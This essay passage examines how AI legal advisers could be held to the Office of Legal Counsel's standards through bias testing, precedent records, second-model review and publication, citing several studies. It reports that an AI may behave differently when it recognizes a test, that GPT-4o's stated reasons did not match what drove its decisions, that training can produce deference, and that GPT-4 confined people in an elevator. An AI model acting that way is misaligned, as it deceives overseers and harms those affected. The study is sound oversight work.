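The best argument for holding an AI to OLC's standard is that outsiders could measure whether it meets that standard. Trevor Morrison's count of OLC's refusals could not show whether OLC did, but testers can choose the questions they put to an AI. If they ran 1,000 pairs of prompts and the conclusion moved toward the client's wish 50 times and away from it 20 times, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. They could repeat the test after every update. An AI may still behave differently when it recognizes a test, so testers should disguise the questions as ordinary requests.

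An AI also has no career to protect. Nobody can threaten to fire it or offer it a judgeship.

An AI adviser doesn't fear dismissal, but this advantage is smaller than it looks because training can produce the same deference. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate answers they agree with more highly. An AI can also favor certain conclusions of its own accord, as the Office's lawyers probably did in 2002.

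*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gives evidence of such leans. Researchers asked six models to choose a side on each of 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. When asked for an argument, all six models argued either side almost equally well. When asked for advice on someone else's decision, all six leaned toward the side they had chosen, though by very different amounts. These were not legal questions, but some disputes about presidential power are just as open. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise that its model argues both sides well, even if the model favors its own side when giving advice.

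Changing what the client wants would not expose this problem, because the model would give the same slanted answer both times. Testers could instead ask whether a President may fire a certain official, once with a Republican President and once with a Democratic one. This would catch partisanship but not a steady preference for presidential power or for a particular way of reading statutes. Lawyers disagree about those preferences, so no test can establish the neutral answer.

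The developer and the agency using the model both have interests in its answers. An AI company sells to the government and is subject to its rules, so it has a stake in questions about AI regulation or federal contracts. The agency writes the instructions that the model receives before any official uses it. It could tell the model to "zealously advance" the client's interests, as Pam Bondi told the Justice Department's lawyers. A model that follows instructions well would then become an advocate, even if the developer's tests had shown it to be neutral. Testers therefore need to examine the system as the agency has set it up, and the agency should not be the only one to choose the test questions.

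An AI adviser's mistakes would also spread further than OLC's. Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI could make legal doctrine "centralized and brittle". OLC centralizes the law only on the relatively few questions it answers. If every agency used the same model, one misreading could affect thousands of decisions before anyone noticed a pattern.

Consulting a second model from another developer would help. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, all three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions. That is about twice as many as chance would predict, but most of the instability still affected only one or two of the models. Demir halved Gemini's wrong citations by accepting its answer only when a second model agreed.

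Agreement between the two models would be less reassuring if both developers had trained them on the same opinions. Disagreement is more useful, because it suggests that a question is close or that one model has made a mistake, and either would be a good reason to send the question to a human lawyer. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner also wants "a human to flip the coin" when a court case is very close, so that people can argue about the result.

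## Could precedent, written reasons and publication carry over to AI?

Once a human lawyer has settled a close question, an agency won't want its AI adviser to answer it differently a week later. OLC guards against such inconsistency by giving great weight to its past opinions, and an AI adviser could work under a similar rule. The agency would keep a record of the AI's rulings, and the AI would have to follow the relevant ones or openly depart from them.

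A model can be consistent without any such record. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a dispute about a car accident 200 times, in eight versions, and it chose the legally correct state's law every time. Each run was separate, so GPT-5 wasn't following its earlier answers.

As at OLC, precedent makes a difference only when the adviser would now decide a question differently. A perfectly consistent model would never do so, but the model its developer replaces it with may. Without a record of the old model's answers, nobody would know what the new one was departing from.

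### From question to record

Suppose the AI in the imaginary sanctions program ruled in March that the agencies must give notice before freezing a resident's bank account. In June, an official asks whether the agencies may freeze a foreign company's warehouse without notice.

| Step | What happens in June | OLC counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The official describes the warehouse, the company and the planned freeze | OLC prefers concrete questions and avoids abstract ones |
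| Retrieval | The system searches the record and finds the March ruling | The lawyers review the Office's prior opinions before drafting |
| Answer | The AI applies the March ruling, or explains why a foreign company is different | Past opinions get "great weight", above all when they decide the same point |
| Departure | If the AI thinks the March ruling was wrong, it identifies the error and refers the question to a lawyer | OLC may reconsider an opinion "through appropriate processes" |
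| Second review | Another model checks the draft against the statute and the March ruling | A second deputy reads the draft with the key sources |
| Entry in the record | The agency stores the question, answer, reasons, sources and model version | OLC files the opinion with its control sheet and the agencies' memoranda |

The agency should have the AI answer the June question before showing it the March ruling, and save that "blind" answer. OLC has no such step. If the blind answer matches the March ruling, precedent made no difference. If it doesn't, the agency knows it is following a ruling the current model would not have made.

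Finding relevant precedents is difficult. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) cites the law professor Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike and different in countless ways, so someone has to know which similarities matter. A search for similar wording might return rulings about warehouse leases and miss the relevant one about bank accounts.

Models also have trouble telling which version of a law applies. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), all nine model configurations in the main test scored above 70 percent on cases under the new version of a statute and below 25 percent on cases under the old one. Newer models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families also did worse on the old law. The record should show which version of the statute each ruling applied and whether the ruling has been withdrawn, so that the AI doesn't have to infer either.

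*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested a simpler system of precedent on decisions about online comments. Three of the five groups studied were Reddit communities deciding whether to remove a comment, and the other two were groups of people rating how toxic a post was. For each new comment, the system retrieved 15 similar past ones. A person or a language model then picked out the true precedents, and the system adopted their outcome. In four of the five groups, this matched the group's own decisions better than applying its written guidelines did, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models.

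Chen and Zhang also let the human participants give their own final answer after seeing the precedents. In the same four groups, these free answers were not significantly better than the ones based on guidelines. The gains came only when the precedents dictated the result, which favors a strict rule if the goal is to match past practice. But the system treated every past decision as correct, so the experiment can't show whether binding precedent leads to better decisions when some of the precedents are wrong.

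### Do models follow precedent?

The simulated war crimes appeal in *Judge AI* tested this directly. The defendant had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and he argued that he was guilty only if he had specifically directed his help toward the crimes. Some of the federal judges received a precedent that rejected this requirement, which favored upholding his conviction, and the others received one that accepted it. The original researchers also varied whether the defendant was remorseful or contemptuous of the tribunal, a difference they considered legally irrelevant.

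Posner and Saran had GPT-4o decide each of the four versions 25 times. When the precedent favored conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, it upheld the conviction all 25 times, while only about 40 percent of the judges did. GPT-4o followed precedent less often when it favored the defendant. Its rate of upholding convictions fell only from 98 percent to about 76 percent, so it went against the precedent in roughly three-quarters of those runs. Posner and Saran suspect that it leans toward affirming because most real appeals fail. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so neither GPT-4o nor the judges had to follow them.

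They then repeated the experiment 14 times with different models and settings. In 13 of the 14, the precedent moved the decisions in the right direction. The exception was GPT-4.1 at one randomness setting, where it tended to decide against the precedent. At a slightly higher setting, it followed the precedent. The finding about sympathy held up less well. The defendant's character affected the results in four repetitions, once in the opposite direction from the judges. All four involved models that could read the full documents. GPT-4o had worked partly from summaries, which may have removed some of the cues.

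Newer models had an easier task in the car accident experiment. Under Wyoming's rule, a court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a looser standard, and its supreme court had applied the law of the state where both parties lived in two decisions. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment followed the law 52 percent of the time, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro always followed it. Many judges may have departed from the law to avoid Kansas's cap on damages, which would have cost a badly injured woman $500,000.

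Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allowed only one answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been a proper use of discretion. Neither experiment tested how a model handles a plainly wrong precedent. An adviser as faithful as GPT-5 would be valuable when the precedents are sound, but it might have followed OLC's 2002 interrogation memorandum just as faithfully.

### Measuring disagreement over written rules

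A stored ruling is itself a text, and different models may read it differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in the rules that developers write for their models. In one example, the researchers told GPT-4 to run an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. During an imaginary epidemic, GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator to protect them, then later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm. Courts limit such shifts through precedent and appeals, but the researchers point out that methods for training AI on written principles have no equivalent.

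Researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and asked five openly available models whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, one on equality and one on acting solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 percent of the conversations.

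The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to tell every model how to interpret the rule. They wrote 12 instructions based on methods that courts use, such as reading the text narrowly or broadly in light of its purpose, and tested them on the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations. For all five, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. But no single method worked best for all five rules, and only a few instructions helped with the rule on humanity's benefit.

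The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. The researchers gave one model each of the 12 instructions in turn, so that it imitated 12 different interpreters, while a smaller model proposed new wordings. They kept those that reduced disagreement, and in one version of the method they also penalized large edits. The table shows the average disagreement in 5,000 conversations they had not used for the rewriting.

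| Original rule for a reply | Rewritten rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
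| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The highest starting score, 0.413, is about what a single dissenter among the 12 would produce in every conversation.

These are large reductions, but the first three rewrites also made the rules easier to satisfy. Interpreters could disagree about whether a soup recipe complied with the original rule to oppose torture, but they would agree that it complied with the rewritten rule not to condone it. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, but a lawyer would notice that a duty to oppose something had become a duty not to support it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a rewritten rule still does what its author intended.

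Only Congress can rewrite a statute to make it clearer, but an agency could use the method on its own rulings. Before storing the March ruling, it could ask several models to apply the draft to 100 invented freezes and have a lawyer reword any passage they interpreted differently. Later models would then be more likely to read the ruling the same way, though the ruling itself could still be wrong.

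### When a new model takes over

A new model version is like a new administration at OLC, because the law stays the same but its interpreter changes. In the car accident cases, GPT-4o followed the law 90 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released later, did so 50 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 always applied South Dakota's standard correctly but never applied Wyoming's rule correctly. If an agency had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, most of its Wyoming answers would have reversed.

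Everyone in government knows when a new President takes office, but an agency may not know when its vendor has updated a model, which may change the model's answers. Carissa Chen put 100 questions about the historical meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, she concluded that the same model might answer a question differently within a few months.

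On the other hand, an agency can test a new model before it takes over, which nobody can do with a new head of OLC. Suppose the agency has 1,000 stored rulings from the old model and puts the same questions to both models without showing them the rulings. The new model gives a different answer in 120 cases, and the old model does so in 50. The new model therefore departs from the rulings about 70 more times than the old model's ordinary instability would explain. Lawyers could examine the 120 cases before the switch, and the new model would follow the old rulings in the meantime.

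### The second reviewer

Unlike a second copy of the same AI model, OLC's second deputy has a separate mind and career from the first, though both work for the same boss. Posner and Saran compare repeated runs of one model to sampling different responses from the same individual.

Suppose a model misreads one statute in ten. If a second reviewer is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent, the two will misread the same statute only about once in 100. A copy of the model will tend to misread the same statutes, so both could be wrong on close to one in ten. The copy would still catch some random slips.

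*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* suggests that a model from another developer is a better reviewer. But it won't catch a mistake that all models tend to make. Since all nine configurations did badly on old versions of statutes, a second model would probably approve a ruling that wrongly applied the new version to an old case. An agency needs human lawyers to check for known shared weaknesses like this one, and to review a random sample of rulings for weaknesses nobody has found yet.

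### Can anyone trust the written reasons?

OLC's written opinions let readers check its arguments, and an AI can easily write similar opinions. But the AI's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. In one variation of their experiment, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that the model should consider it too. The precedent then no longer had a measurable effect on the model's decisions, but the model still cited precedent in 89 percent of its explanations. In another variation, they asked it to evaluate the conviction as a legal scholar. It became more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, but its explanations never mentioned sympathy.

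Human explanations also leave out factors that influenced the decision. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy either, though it seems to have affected their votes. O'Keefe and colleagues note that judicial opinions often intentionally omit parts of the reasoning behind them. A written explanation is therefore weak evidence of what caused a decision, but it is still useful because readers can judge whether the argument is sound and affected people can contest it.

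An agency can test an AI's stated reason by changing the facts the AI relied on. If the AI says it departed from an earlier ruling because Congress had amended the statute, the agency can ask the same question with the old text. If the AI still departs, the amendment probably wasn't the real cause. The agency should run this test on every departure, because a false reason would hide a change of policy.

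### Publishing the rulings

If an agency published its AI's rulings, outsiders could look for contradictions, compare how similar people were treated and, where the model is publicly available, ask it the same questions. OLC's committee considers opinions for publication one at a time, but an AI might issue thousands of rulings a week, so an agency would need to publish them by default and have people review only the exceptions to publication.

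Some exceptions to publication are necessary. If the agency published the warehouse question in June, the company could empty the warehouse before the freeze. Often a delay would be enough, and the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) already provides for reconsidering publication later in such cases. The agency could meanwhile publish the number of rulings it was withholding, which OLC doesn't do.

Publication can also help people get around the rules. If a ruling showed that the freeze covers companies in which a sanctioned person owns at least half the shares, sanctioned owners would cut their stakes to 49 percent. This risk is a weak reason to keep rulings secret, since people are entitled to know the law and the agency can change the rule. It is a better reason to withhold the methods investigators use to detect hidden owners.

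Precedent also gives officials a new way to game the rules. An agency that wants a favorable precedent could ask the AI about 50 invented cases, keep the most helpful answer and cite it when a real case arrives. OLC's preference for concrete questions would help. Only rulings on real decisions should count as precedent, and the record should include every attempt to ask a question, not just the last one.

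A less obvious drawback of publication is that developers may train later models on the rulings, and those models could then repeat an old answer from memory when the agency wants a fresh opinion. Posner and Saran checked for this kind of contamination in their experiment by asking GPT-5 where the test materials came from, and it couldn't identify the source. An agency could keep some rulings unpublished for a time and use them to test new models.

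### Reconsidering a ruling

An AI should be able to question a past ruling but not overturn it. Otherwise each new model could discard its predecessor's work, and the developer would in effect control the agency's legal positions by updating the model. The agency's general counsel could reconsider rulings on the agency's own statutes, while OLC would handle constitutional questions and disputes between agencies. The agency would have to stop using a ruling at once if it conflicted with a court order, a new statute or an OLC opinion.

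Officials mostly ask OLC to reconsider opinions that block what they want to do, and they would probably do the same with an AI's rulings. People harmed by a ruling should therefore be able to request reconsideration too. A regular review of randomly chosen rulings would catch mistakes that favor the agency and that the people affected don't know about.

The greatest danger is that later rulings will copy an early mistake. Suppose the March ruling was wrong, and 400 later rulings have followed it by December. A model that searches the record will find 401 rulings in agreement, though 400 of them only copied the first. Caputo calls these models "majoritarian machines" because they tend to adopt whatever view is most common in their training data. If a developer trains the next model on the record, that model may repeat the mistake even in its blind answers.

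This is the drift that John Dehn feared at OLC, but it would happen in months. The saved blind answers offer some protection. If they contradicted the March ruling in 300 of the 400 later cases, a lawyer should review that ruling, but shouldn't count the answers as 300 independent opinions, since they all came from the same model.

The agency could also have the first ruling on any question expire after a year unless a lawyer confirmed it. That would make planning harder for anyone who relied on the ruling, but a reversal ten years later would make it harder still.

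When a lawyer finds a mistake, the record makes it easier to correct. Each entry lists the earlier rulings it relied on, so the agency could trace all 400 decisions back to March, find the people whose assets it had frozen without proper notice, and reopen their cases.
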